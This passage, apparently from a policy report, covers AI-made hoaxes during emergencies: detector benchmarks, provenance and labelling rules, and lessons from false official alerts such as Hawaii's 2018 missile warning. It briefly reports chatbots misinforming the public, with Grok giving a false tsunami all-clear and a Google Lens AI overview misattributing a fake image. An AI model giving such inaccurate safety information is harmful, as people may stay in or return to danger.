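At a 1% chance of damage, the detector saves money, but the faster inspection saves more. At 5%, trusting the detector costs more than stopping trains every time, because a train would occasionally run onto a broken bridge. Trusting the detector and always stopping cost the same at about 3.7%, and few officers could tell in the middle of the night whether the chance of damage was above or below that.

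In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the British transport minister Lord Hendy said that Network Rail had treated a suspicious picture like a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases, staff slow or stop trains and send someone to inspect while they check CCTV, structural sensors and reports from drivers.

If operators stop trains after every suspicious report, hoaxers can easily disrupt the railway. With the invented costs, a £100,000 camera that shortened each stoppage to 30 minutes would pay for itself after about three hoaxes. But no railway can afford a camera on every bridge, so for most bridges the fastest check will come from a driver who has just crossed or a worker who lives nearby.

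The threshold is much higher when acting is expensive. If evacuating a town costs £1 million and failing to evacuate it before a flood costs £20 million, ordering an evacuation makes sense only if the chance of flooding is above 5%. A picture that is probably fake wouldn't justify the order, but it would be reason enough to send someone to look at the river and to get buses ready.

### Image detectors

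The detector figures come from *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. The fakes came from news reports, fact checks and social media posts, and a person verified the evidence for each.

| Detectors | Fakes caught | Real photographs called fake |
|---|---|---|
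| Ten visual detectors (average) | 28% | 12% |
| Six AI models specialised in forensics (average) | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models (average) | 52% | 6% |
| Best overall, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 1.6% |

At least three-quarters of the detectors accepted 37% of the fakes as real. Every visual detector also scored lower than it had averaged on eight older tests. One fell from 95% to 61% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, so a vendor's accuracy figure may be a poor guide to how well a detector works on pictures from a real emergency.

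Small edits were the hardest to catch. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited pictures, and in 17 cases most detectors accepted both versions. In one of the 17, someone had erased two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone, and no detector told the two versions apart. A hoaxer can fake damage to a particular bridge by editing a real photograph of it, so the 60% figure may be too optimistic for such a case. The fire hazard example is also a reason for officials to get the all-clear from someone they know rather than from a stranger's picture.

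General-purpose models relied partly on what surrounded the image. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI use, such as a watermark, and the text of the claim, their detection rate fell by 45 percentage points. It is therefore better to give such a model the whole post. Information about events also helped. The model Kimi rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire, but no model has that information about a bridge an hour after an earthquake.

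*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested 17 detection methods and 10 vision-language models and found that they became notably less accurate after images had been shared online or re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen.

### Text detectors

Emergency services also read social media posts to find out who needs help, and a false report of trapped people could send a boat to the wrong street. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested whether software can pick out such posts when AI has written them. They started with 3,000 posts that people had written during nine disasters, and made three more versions of each:

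| Version | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Original post | Human |
| Original with spelling and grammar corrected by AI | Human |
| New AI post based on the same facts | AI |
| The AI post with some fear, sadness, anger or hope added | AI |

Fourteen combinations of detection method and language model were tested on the 12,000 texts. The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a random AI post as more AI-like than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5. The combinations scored between 0.402 and 0.517, and OSM-Det, a detector made for social media, scored 0.521.

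Someone could die if a real call for help is wrongly discarded, so Zhou and Zhan also used posts from other disasters to set each detector to flag no more than about 5% of human posts. The best of the 14 combinations then caught 3.6% of AI posts and flagged 5.5% of human ones, which is worse than flagging posts at random.

Retraining part of OSM-Det on other disasters raised its score to 0.817, but this figure is misleading. Data cleaning had left a retweet mark without a username in about 11% of the AI posts and almost none of the human posts. A crude classifier using seven surface features, such as hashtags and length, scored 0.784 at separating the original posts from the factual AI versions. The retrained detector scored only 0.733 on the same comparison, and 0.594 after the researchers removed the clues.

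Even with those clues, the retrained detector would be risky to use as a filter. At its cautious setting, it caught 28.1% of AI posts and flagged 1.7% of human ones. If 50 out of 1,000 rescue requests were AI-made, it would flag about 14 of those 50 and about 16 real requests.

One small language model wrote all the AI posts, and the detectors relied on fairly old models, so newer detectors may do better. But the original posts averaged 15 words, which gives any detector little text to analyze. In 7% of cases, the corrected human post and the factual AI post were identical, so no detector could tell them apart.

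Dispatchers learn more about a rescue request by calling back, or by checking whether other people nearby report the same thing, than by trying to work out whether AI wrote it. Someone trapped by a flood may use a chatbot to translate a real message, and a hoaxer can write a false one without AI.

### Provenance data, watermarks and image searches

Provenance data is signed information attached to a file. The main standard, C2PA, lets a camera or editing program record where an image came from, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove this data. A hoaxer can also remove it on purpose, so a picture without it may be real or fake.

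Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, measured what happens on social media. In September 2026 they made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, and 15 of the files carried machine-readable signs of AI use. They uploaded them to four platforms and looked for AI labels 24 hours later:

| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
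| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

Most of the original signs were gone when the files were downloaded again, but those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read had mostly survived. A 24-hour wait is also much too long for an emergency, and the test does not show how many labels appeared in the first hour.

Even intact provenance data can't prove that a scene is real. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that the data describes a file's history, not whether its content is true. For example, a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a staged accident.

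Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark that stays in an image after resizing. In September 2025 it helped Full Fact identify two pictures as likely AI-made, after five British news organisations had used them in reports on an earthquake in Afghanistan (*‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets were likely made with AI*, 2025). Full Fact opened the pictures in Google Lens, chose "about this image" and found the note "made with Google AI". The check is quick and anyone can do it, but it can't show how much of a picture AI changed. A resident might use an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph of real damage, so a watermark alone is not enough reason to restart trains that were stopped because of a picture.

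A reverse image search can expose recycled fakes, such as many of the 2025 tsunami clips, and it may turn up the original of an edited photograph. It finds nothing if the picture is newly made. Full Fact could not trace the Afghan pictures to their source, even though media in several countries had used them.

### What the public can check

People at home have fewer tools and often less time. If they can afford to check before taking shelter or leaving, some checks are much better than others:

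| Check | What it can show | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open the authority's own page from a bookmark | Whether the authority issued the alert | The page is overloaded or out of date |
| Try a second official channel, such as local radio | Whether the alert went out more widely | The real alert used only one channel |
| Look for a named place and a time | Whether the message is specific enough to act on | A careful forger includes both |
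| Phone someone near the scene | Whether there is visible damage or danger | The danger is invisible, or they have only seen the same post |
| Look for an AI label on the post | That AI was probably involved | There is no label, which proves nothing |
| Ask a chatbot | Sometimes, that a picture is fake | It says that the picture is real or that there is no danger |

The first two are the most reliable because a forger would have to break into an official system to defeat them. Using a bookmark or typing the address matters because a link or QR code in a forged alert can lead to a forged page.

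General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, did best in the image test. If half of the suspicious pictures people see are fake, Gemini's figures imply that its "fake" verdicts would be right about 97% of the time, but its "real" verdicts only about 71% of the time. The test used a carefully worded prompt, and results can be worse in ordinary use. The Google Lens AI overview attributed a fake image of the Huntingdon train attack to the BBC. In other searches by Full Fact, it described the same image as publicity for a television drama and as a police training exercise. The overview is separate from the "about this image" note, which appears in the same tool.

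The danger can be real even when a picture of it is fake. In July 2025, fake videos of giant waves circulated during a real tsunami warning. Anyone who finds that a video is fake still has to check whether a warning is in force.

AI labels are often missing from deepfakes, where they matter most. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for subjects such as floods, war and elections, and judged 43 of the 400 posts they examined to be deepfakes. In EU law, that term also covers realistic fakes of places and events. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform's AI label. The researchers also report, from earlier research, that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

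### What authorities can prepare

**One page for live alerts.** Residents can check an alert quickly only if they already know where to look. An authority can list its live alerts on one web page and print the same short address for it on tax bills, signs and every alert it sends. The page should be simple enough to stay up when many people visit at once, unlike Hawaii's emergency website, which was apparently down during the July 2025 tsunami warning. Each alert should appear on the page when it reaches people's phones. If the page usually lags by ten minutes, residents who check immediately will wrongly conclude that a real alert is fake. When there is no alert, the page should show that, along with the time of the last update.

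If every evacuation order gives the sender, place, deadline and action in the same sequence, real alerts won't raise suspicion through odd wording, and careless forgeries will stand out. But AI makes the format easy to copy, so an authority should never present it as proof that an alert is genuine. A reference number that people can look up on the authority's alert page is more useful, because a forger can't add an invented number to that page.

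Beaty recommends "prebunking", which means showing people typical fakes, such as exaggerated damage footage and forged warnings, before the hurricane or wildfire season. He compares it to vaccination. The idea is reasonable, but he cites no trial of it with emergency warnings, and there may not have been one. The support is indirect. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies in which AI labels helped people recognise AI content or helped counter misinformation, and German newspaper readers who took a quiz on AI images later visited the newspaper more often.

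Telling people about generative AI can also make them more doubtful, as explainer videos did in the Canadian experiment. Studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues similarly found that AI labels can reduce belief in true claims illustrated with AI content. This could affect an agency that uses an AI-made picture to explain a real flood risk.

A notice is probably safer if it mostly explains how to confirm a real alert. Tips on spotting fakes go out of date, and people who rely on them may reject a blurry but genuine photograph. A better message would be "If you get an evacuation order, you can confirm it on this page or on local radio". Authorities should publish it well before the season so that any extra scepticism has time to fade.

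An authority could test a notice cheaply by sending it to half of a panel of residents and then showing the whole panel a mixture of real and forged alerts. It should use the notice only if the residents who received it reject more forgeries than the others do, without rejecting more real alerts or taking longer to accept them.

### Labelling duties and platform rules

In the European Union, most of the AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*. That deadline has passed, and companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The upload test took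 place before the deadline, so repeating it in 2027 could show whether the marking requirement has made a difference.

Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must label them visibly. The European Commission says they must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest if nobody has reviewed it. An emergency agency can avoid having to label AI-written alerts by having an official check each one, which it should do anyway.

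The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to the public. It suggests labelling deepfakes as one way to do this but does not directly require it, so the platforms' own rules differ a good deal. As of August 2026, Instagram required users to label realistic AI video and sound but not still images, so a fake photograph of a bridge would not have needed a label. TikTok and YouTube required labels on realistic AI content in general. X made labels optional but banned some kinds of manipulated media.

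Platforms can also mislabel a real photograph as AI-made, which would be serious if the photograph came from an emergency agency. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such a mistake. YouTube now lets users remove labels added by its newest detection system. Before an emergency, agencies should find out whom to contact at each platform.

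California's rules also took effect on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that large AI providers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free public detection tool. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* only requires each tool to recognise its own provider's output, so someone checking a picture of unknown origin may have to try several. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms* reports that from 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data, show users whether it indicates AI use, and let them inspect it. These checks won't help if the hoaxer has removed the data.

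### Who pays for a hoax

Most of these duties fall on companies, not on the person who posts a hoax. The EU's duty to label deepfakes exempts people who act in a purely personal capacity, and Rijsbosch and colleagues think this exemption could cover a large share of social media users. Under California's law, state authorities can seek penalties but private parties can't sue, so a rail operator couldn't use it to recover its costs.

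After the Lancaster hoax, CMS asked who should pay when a hoax leads to inspections and refunds, and the answer is unclear. Older laws against hoaxes may apply whether or not someone used AI, but the authorities would first have to identify the person responsible and might have to prove intent to deceive. That would be hard if the picture began as a joke among friends and a stranger then posted it as news. Even a successful claim might recover little, since few people could pay for 32 delayed trains. Operators should therefore budget for these stoppages themselves.

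## Cancelling a false alarm and keeping public trust

An authority that has frightened people by mistake has to reassure them quickly, without leading anyone to ignore a real danger. Apparently nobody has studied how well this works after an AI-made fake, so the best evidence comes from official errors. In each of these five cases, a genuine official channel carried the false alert:

| Case | Message | Cause | Time until correction | What anyone measured afterwards |
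|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, January 2018 | Missile approaching, take shelter | Officer mistook a drill for an attack | 38 minutes | Tweets, and a volunteer survey on behaviour and trust |
| Ontario, January 2020 | Incident at a nuclear plant | Duty officer's error | 108 minutes | Nothing known |
| Los Angeles County, January 2025 | Evacuation warning | Software lost the map of the target area | 22 minutes | Nothing known |
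| Carnation, Washington, 2020–2024 | Dam has failed, evacuate | Crew's mistake, then repeated faults | Unknown; the first siren lasted over 40 minutes | Only accounts from residents and the mayor |
| Israel, July 2026 | Missile alerts expected within minutes | Probably a phone carrier's repair | "A short time" | Nothing known |

### Hawaii's missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an approaching ballistic missile to phones, radios and televisions across the state. The warning included the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, Wiley (2018) told the FCC how a drill had led to the alert. During a shift change, a supervisor at the agency played a recorded message to three warning officers without telling them beforehand. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained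 the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer, who reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise", chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at a confirmation prompt that was worded the same for tests and live alerts.

By 8:10 a.m. the agency knew that no missile was coming, but it took another 35 minutes to send a correction to phones and broadcasters:

| Time | What officials did |
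|---|---|
| 8:10 | Confirmed with the US military that there had been no launch |
| 8:12 | Cancelled further transmission of the alert |
| 8:13–8:26 | Called counties and broadcasters while public calls jammed the agency's lines |
| 8:20 | Posted a denial on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | Governor shared the denial, after a delay because he didn't know his Twitter password |
| 8:27 | Met to discuss sending a second alert |
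| 8:31 | Began writing it, after consulting FEMA |
| 8:45 | Sent it |

Staff spent 17 of the 35 minutes on other tasks before they met to discuss a second alert. They took 4 minutes to agree on it and 14 to write and send it. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), a review of the incident for the governor, found that the system had no ready-made way to announce a false alarm. The missile checklist also left out a call to the agency's press officer. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay.

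During the 38 minutes, most people looked for information instead of taking shelter at once, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, which summarises a survey of residents. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), who report the survey in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, recruited respondents through social media and email, so their sample was probably more active online than most of Hawaii. In the survey, 16% had seen and shared a tweet by the congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard saying the alert was false, but the share across the state was probably lower.

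Respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. This may mean a false alarm mainly damages trust in warnings of the same kind. But Hawaii has real tsunamis and has not had a missile attack in living memory, so people might have given the same answer before the false alarm.

Two studies used tweets to track how people reacted to the false alert. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* describes an analysis of 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, who were probably residents. The anxiety they expressed rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the correction, or about 9% in total, and some people remained more anxious than usual for at least two days. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes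 before the correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people asked whether the threat was real, passed the alert on and expressed fear. Blame and mistrust of the authorities emerged as themes only afterwards, once people knew the alert was false. Murthy and colleagues do not report how many tweets expressed mistrust, so it is unclear how common it was.

Hara wrote that the false alarm had "severely degraded" public trust. If so, the damage did not stop people from responding to the tsunami warning of July 2025, when so many left that they jammed Oʻahu's roads. That response is encouraging but weak evidence, because seven and a half years had passed, tsunamis were a more familiar hazard, and nobody knows how many people would have left without the missile alert.

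### Los Angeles County's evacuation warning

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, with several wildfires burning, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire. The warning went to phones across the county, which has nearly 10 million people. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) explains that the map of the target area never reached the phone alert channel of IPAWS. Genasys, which makes the county's alerting software, blamed a network disruption. Its software did not warn the operator that the map was missing and the alert would go to the whole county.

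The wording added to the confusion. According to a CNN report on the website of TV station KEYT, the alert said there was a warning for "your area" but did not name the fire or the neighbourhoods. A resident of Long Beach, far from the Kenneth Fire, could not tell from the text that it was meant for other people.

Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that the cancellation should have stopped more phones from receiving the alert. But some phones kept receiving old alerts over the following days, including ones from other authorities. One of these "echoes" woke many people at 4:24 the next morning. LAist's *LA County has some answers* reports that phones received no correction after it, and that the county took nearly three hours to issue a notice admitting the error. The notice sent people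 to an online map, which wasn't loading at 7:30 a.m.

County staff were also confused. *As Eaton blaze burned in January, officials were just as confused* (Kofsky, 2025) quotes a text message in which one coordinator told a colleague, "We didn't send anything out. Promise." The county wrote to a general FCC mailbox for help.

The county's early explanation of the echoes was wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *After faulty cell alerts during fire emergency, L.A. County overhauls its system* (2025) reports that the county blamed mobile phone masts sending stored alerts as they came back online. Garcia's investigation later rejected this and attributed the echoes to overloaded networks, alerts without unique identifiers, and alerts that stayed active for too long.

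The county later sent several mudflow warnings without further errors. No published figures show how many people acted on them.

### Ontario, Carnation and Israel

At 7:23 a.m. on 12 January 2020, the Ontario government sent millions of phones around Toronto a vague alert about a nonexistent incident at the Pickering nuclear plant. In *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires*, Rozdilsky and Baldasaro attribute the alert to a duty officer's mistake and criticise the decision to wait 108 minutes before sending a correction. The solicitor general apologised. The delay was particularly bad for a nuclear alert because people could not have reassured themselves by looking outside.

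In Carnation, Washington, the dam siren had sounded a test every Wednesday at noon for decades, and children learned to run for high ground if they heard it at any other time. When a crew set it off by mistake on a Tuesday in July 2020, it blared for more than 40 minutes. One resident told Nautilus that a man in a passing car, who had seen a Facebook post, told her it was a false alarm. She wasn't sure whether to believe him until a sheriff confirmed it.

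The repairs did not restore confidence for long. After the sixth false alarm, in August 2023, the town declared a state of emergency. Seattle, which owns the dam, installed a new system that October, but residents complained that they could hardly hear it. The siren gave its eighth false alarm the following March.

On 12 July 2026, during a night and morning of fighting between the United States and Iran, some phones in central Israel mistakenly received a message that missile alerts were expected within minutes and that people should move closer to shelter. The fighting gave people good reason to believe the message. Israel National News' *Panic in central Israel* (2026) reports that the army announced a technical error "a short time later" and said it did not suspect a security incident. The city of Bnei Brak added that people did not need to enter shelters. The Israeli news site ynet reported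 that the fault was probably at a phone carrier, where a repair appeared to have resent old messages to customers.

### Single and repeated errors

People seem to forgive one false alarm more readily than a series, although these cases can't prove it. Israel had the most promising case, a single false alarm with a quick explanation, but there is no record of how the same people responded to the next real alert. Hawaii also had a single false alarm but was slow to correct it, and many people there later responded to a tsunami warning.

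Carnation is the best example of repeated false alarms. Each new one also tested how people would respond to a real alarm, because nobody who heard the siren could know it was false. The mayor's account of an empty evacuation site suggests that few people responded. But according to Nautilus, he found nobody there each time, which would include the first alarm, when residents fled and jammed the road west. Some people may therefore have left by another route after later alarms too. Counting the cars leaving town would have been a better measure.

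The director of Carnation's senior centre said that her organisation understands evacuation procedures better after the false alarms. Two risk communicators writing in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, urged Hawaii's officials to use the public's attention to improve preparedness instead of hoping that people would forget. Such efforts will probably work better after one false alarm than after eight.

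### Five steps for cancelling an alert

**The authority needs to confirm that the alert is false.** The quickest way is to ask whoever would know about the danger, such as the military for a missile or the fire commander for a wildfire. In Hawaii this took three minutes. The authority also needs to check its own records, but that isn't enough. Staff in Los Angeles found no active alerts in their system while phones were still receiving them, and a danger can be real even if the authority did not send the message about it.

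If confirmation takes longer than a few minutes, the authority should tell people that it is checking and what to do meanwhile. For a missile or tornado, the safest advice is to stay in shelter, since a few more minutes there do little harm. For an evacuation, it may be better to tell people to get ready but not to leave yet, unless the danger could reach them before the authority finishes checking.

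**A correction should go out through the same channel as the false alert.** Cancelling an alert in the software does not tell people it was false. Wiley explains that the command Hawaii used at 8:12 a.m. instructed equipment to stop repeating the alert, but did not remove the message from phones or send an all-clear. An operator who sees "cancelled" on the screen may easily think nothing more needs to be done.

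Social media is faster than a second phone alert but can't replace it. In Hawaii, 35,000 users shared the corrective tweets, yet anxiety on Twitter continued to rise until the official correction. UC Irvine's researchers also found that some people did not know whether to believe the tweets. An earlier phone alert might not have calmed everyone, but it would have reached people who weren't online and come from the same source as the warning. An authority should post a denial online at once and send the phone alert as soon as it can, without delaying either for the other.

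A correction sent at night may wake people who slept through the false alarm. This is a reason to send it quickly, while the people who heard the alarm are still awake, and to consider more carefully whether to send a loud one three hours later.

Preparing a correction in advance saves the most time. If Hawaii had prepared one and sent it as soon as it confirmed the error, people might have received it by about 8:12 a.m. instead of 8:45. The agency has since written a correction template. An authority should also decide beforehand who may approve a correction, and practise sending one in a test system.

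A correction should say what was wrong and what remains in force. The Los Angeles correction began "Disregard last EVACUATION WARNING" and explained that the warning was only for the Kenneth Fire. This was short and clear to most people. But if a family near another fire had received a genuine warning a few minutes before the correction, that would have been their "last" warning, and they might not have known which fire it was about. Giving the time of the false alert avoids this problem, and the county has since added the date and time to its message templates.

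Other officials in the area did better on this point. The city's emergency department wrote that "Evacuation orders have not changed" and linked to a map, according to NBC Los Angeles (2025). PVP Ready's *Incorrect Emergency Alert Sent Out County-Wide* (2025), a notice to Palos Verdes Peninsula residents, said there were no new warnings there and reminded them of an older one for a single neighbourhood.

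The correction should also say what people should do now. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, warnings without guidance made people much more inclined to look for more information. The same is probably true of cancellations, since people sheltering in a bathtub with their children need to know whether they can come out.

**Explaining the cause may help.** Many people want to know who or what was responsible. Murthy and colleagues quote a Twitter user who demanded to know "who is behind this". Some indirect evidence suggests that an explanation helps. Drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause, and people in the road-salting game coped better when they could see the probability of a freeze. But nobody has tested whether explaining a false emergency alert makes people more likely to act on the next one.

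An early explanation should cover only what the authority knows. In the first hour, "We sent this by mistake and are finding out why" is enough. On the afternoon of the Los Angeles alert, the mayor of Long Beach blamed the county fire department, which the message named as its sender, but the fault was in the software. The county more carefully called its account of the echoes preliminary, so it could correct the account later without appearing to have lied.

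After a false alarm, an agency should tell the public what it has fixed. Within 17 days, Hawaii's agency announced that two officers would have to approve every alert and test, and that supervisors would get advance notice of drills. Los Angeles County let the state send its alerts until Genasys had added and tested safeguards, then returned to its own system on 30 January. The software now warns operators before they send a message to the whole county. These changes make another error less likely, whether or not the public hears about them.

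The authority should test a repair thoroughly before announcing it. Carnation's new system was first too quiet and then gave another false alarm, so residents had reason to doubt the next promise of a repair. The authority should also publish a full account of what happened. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that the county's outside review of the January fires left out the false alert. One county official explained that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. That may be correct, but people near both fires received the false alert.

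### A sample cancellation

In this invented example, Hill County has sent everyone an evacuation warning meant for one neighbourhood, while another fire is burning elsewhere:

> Hill County Emergency Office, 4:05 PM: We sent the 3:56 PM evacuation warning to the whole county by mistake. It is only for West Ridge, where people should still get ready to leave. If you are not in West Ridge, ignore that message. All other evacuation orders and warnings STILL APPLY. See the map on the county alert page or listen to local radio.

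The message is 350 characters long, so it fits within the 360-character limit for phone alerts. Some phones and networks can show only 90 characters, and the county would need a shorter version for them:

> 3:56 PM evacuation warning is for West Ridge ONLY. All other orders and warnings apply.

This has 87 characters and leaves out the sender, the admission of a mistake and the map, because knowing which warnings still apply is more important. If there is no danger anywhere, as in Hawaii, the full message can be simpler. It should say that there is no missile, that people can leave shelter, and that the authority sent the alert by mistake.

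### The danger of a false all-clear

A badly worded cancellation can do more harm than the false alarm. The day after the Los Angeles error, about 153,000 people were under evacuation orders and another 167,000 under evacuation warnings, according to California Insider. If 1% of them had thought the correction cancelled their own order or warning, 3,200 people might have stayed in or returned to a dangerous area. Adding a sentence to the cancellation about which orders and warnings remain in force could prevent much of this confusion.

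When another emergency is under way, a second person should read the correction before it goes out, even if this takes a minute or two. They should check whether someone in the danger zone could take it to mean that it is safe to stay. When there is no other emergency, speed matters more and a prepared message needs less checking.

Forgers can also fake all-clears. They don't need frightening pictures to do it, and people may be quick to believe the message because they want to go home. Chatbots can also produce a false all-clear that nobody forged, as Grok did during the 2025 tsunami warning. An authority can reduce the risk by saying in the original warning how it will announce the end of the danger, for example "Stay away until we send an all-clear by phone and post it on the county alert page."

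Residents should be more cautious about an all-clear than about a warning. Someone who is already safe can usually wait for a second official source before going back. Waiting may keep them away from home for perhaps half an hour longer than necessary, but it may save their life if the all-clear is fake.

### Denying a fake

When the alert is a fake, the authority has no message of its own to cancel. It may not hear about the fake until a resident calls, and it doesn't know who has seen it. Viral posts fade quickly, so a denial that takes an afternoon to approve may come after most people have seen the fake and stopped paying attention.

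Officials can check a suspicious alert faster if they keep one complete record of the alerts they have sent, which every duty officer can open. Without it, they may have to text each other to ask, as staff did in Los Angeles. An alert that isn't in the record could be a forgery or an old alert that a carrier has sent again, so officials should not blame hackers until they know which it is. They can say "We did not issue this alert" straight away, provided they have also checked that the danger isn't real.

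The next decision is whether a denial would do more good than harm. *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) cites two meta-analyses that found correction effective against misinformation. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested warning labels on false information with 2,049 people. Labels from a platform, fact-checkers, an AI system and other users all reduced trust in the information, and all except those from other users made people less willing to share it. AI labels worked best among people with little trust in news organisations. Horne did not test labels from an alerting authority, and participants' answers may not match what frightened people do.

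However, a correction can change beliefs without preventing disruption. In *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption*, Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2021) estimated how false rumours and their corrections affect society, and found that correcting a rumour did not necessarily reduce the confusion. One possible reason is that people respond to what they expect others to do. If a county denies that it has ordered an evacuation, a driver who believes the denial may still leave early to avoid traffic, in case her neighbours believe the fake order.

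The number of people who have already seen the fake makes a large difference. Suppose a county has 100,000 residents and one in five of those who see a fake evacuation notice believe it. A denial sent to every phone convinces 80% of the believers, but it worries or misleads one in 200 of the people who had not seen the fake. These figures are invented:

| Residents who saw the fake | Believers the denial corrects | Others it worries or misleads |
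|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80 | 498 |
| 3,000 | 480 | 485 |
| 20,000 | 3,200 | 400 |

In this example, a phone alert does more good than harm once about 3,000 people have seen the fake. If fewer have seen it, the authority can reply under the post or ask a member of the chat group to share the denial there. Either way, the denial reaches few people who haven't seen the fake. *Social Correction on Social Media* notes that people often rely on comments to judge whether a post is credible. The county should also update its alert page, because people who look there are already in doubt.

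An authority deciding whether to deny a fake warning should consider the harm it could cause as well as how many people have seen it. If a fake tells people to drive towards a wildfire, the authority should deny it widely even if only 50 people have seen it, because anyone who believes it could die. It can ignore a vague storm post that advises people to charge their phones, unless residents start calling about it.

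The best way to deny a fake depends on how it reached people:

| Type of fake | What the authority should do |
|---|---|
| Channel intrusion | Lock the intruder out, then send a correction through the same channel; use other channels until it is secure |
| Imitation alert | Say that it did not issue the alert and which real alerts are in force, first in the places where the fake is spreading |
| Fabricated disaster evidence | Report the actual state of the place in the picture, with the time of the inspection |

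When someone breaks into a warning channel, officials usually need to deny the false alert widely, because everyone who uses the channel may have received it. When intruders hijacked Ukraine's air-raid app, the air force posted its denial on Telegram. Many of the app's users may not follow the air force there, so officials have reason to arrange in advance for broadcasters to read out such denials.

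When fabricated evidence causes alarm, reporting the actual conditions is usually more useful than proving that AI made the picture. Passengers told that "engineers inspected Carlisle Bridge at 2 a.m. and found no damage" would have the information they need even if nobody ever learned where the picture came from. Reporting the conditions is also safer when the danger is real. If officials say during a tsunami warning that a video of a giant wave is fake, some people will conclude that there is no tsunami. The denial should therefore begin with the real warning: "The tsunami warning is still in force. Stay away from the coast. The video of a wave hitting the harbour is fake."
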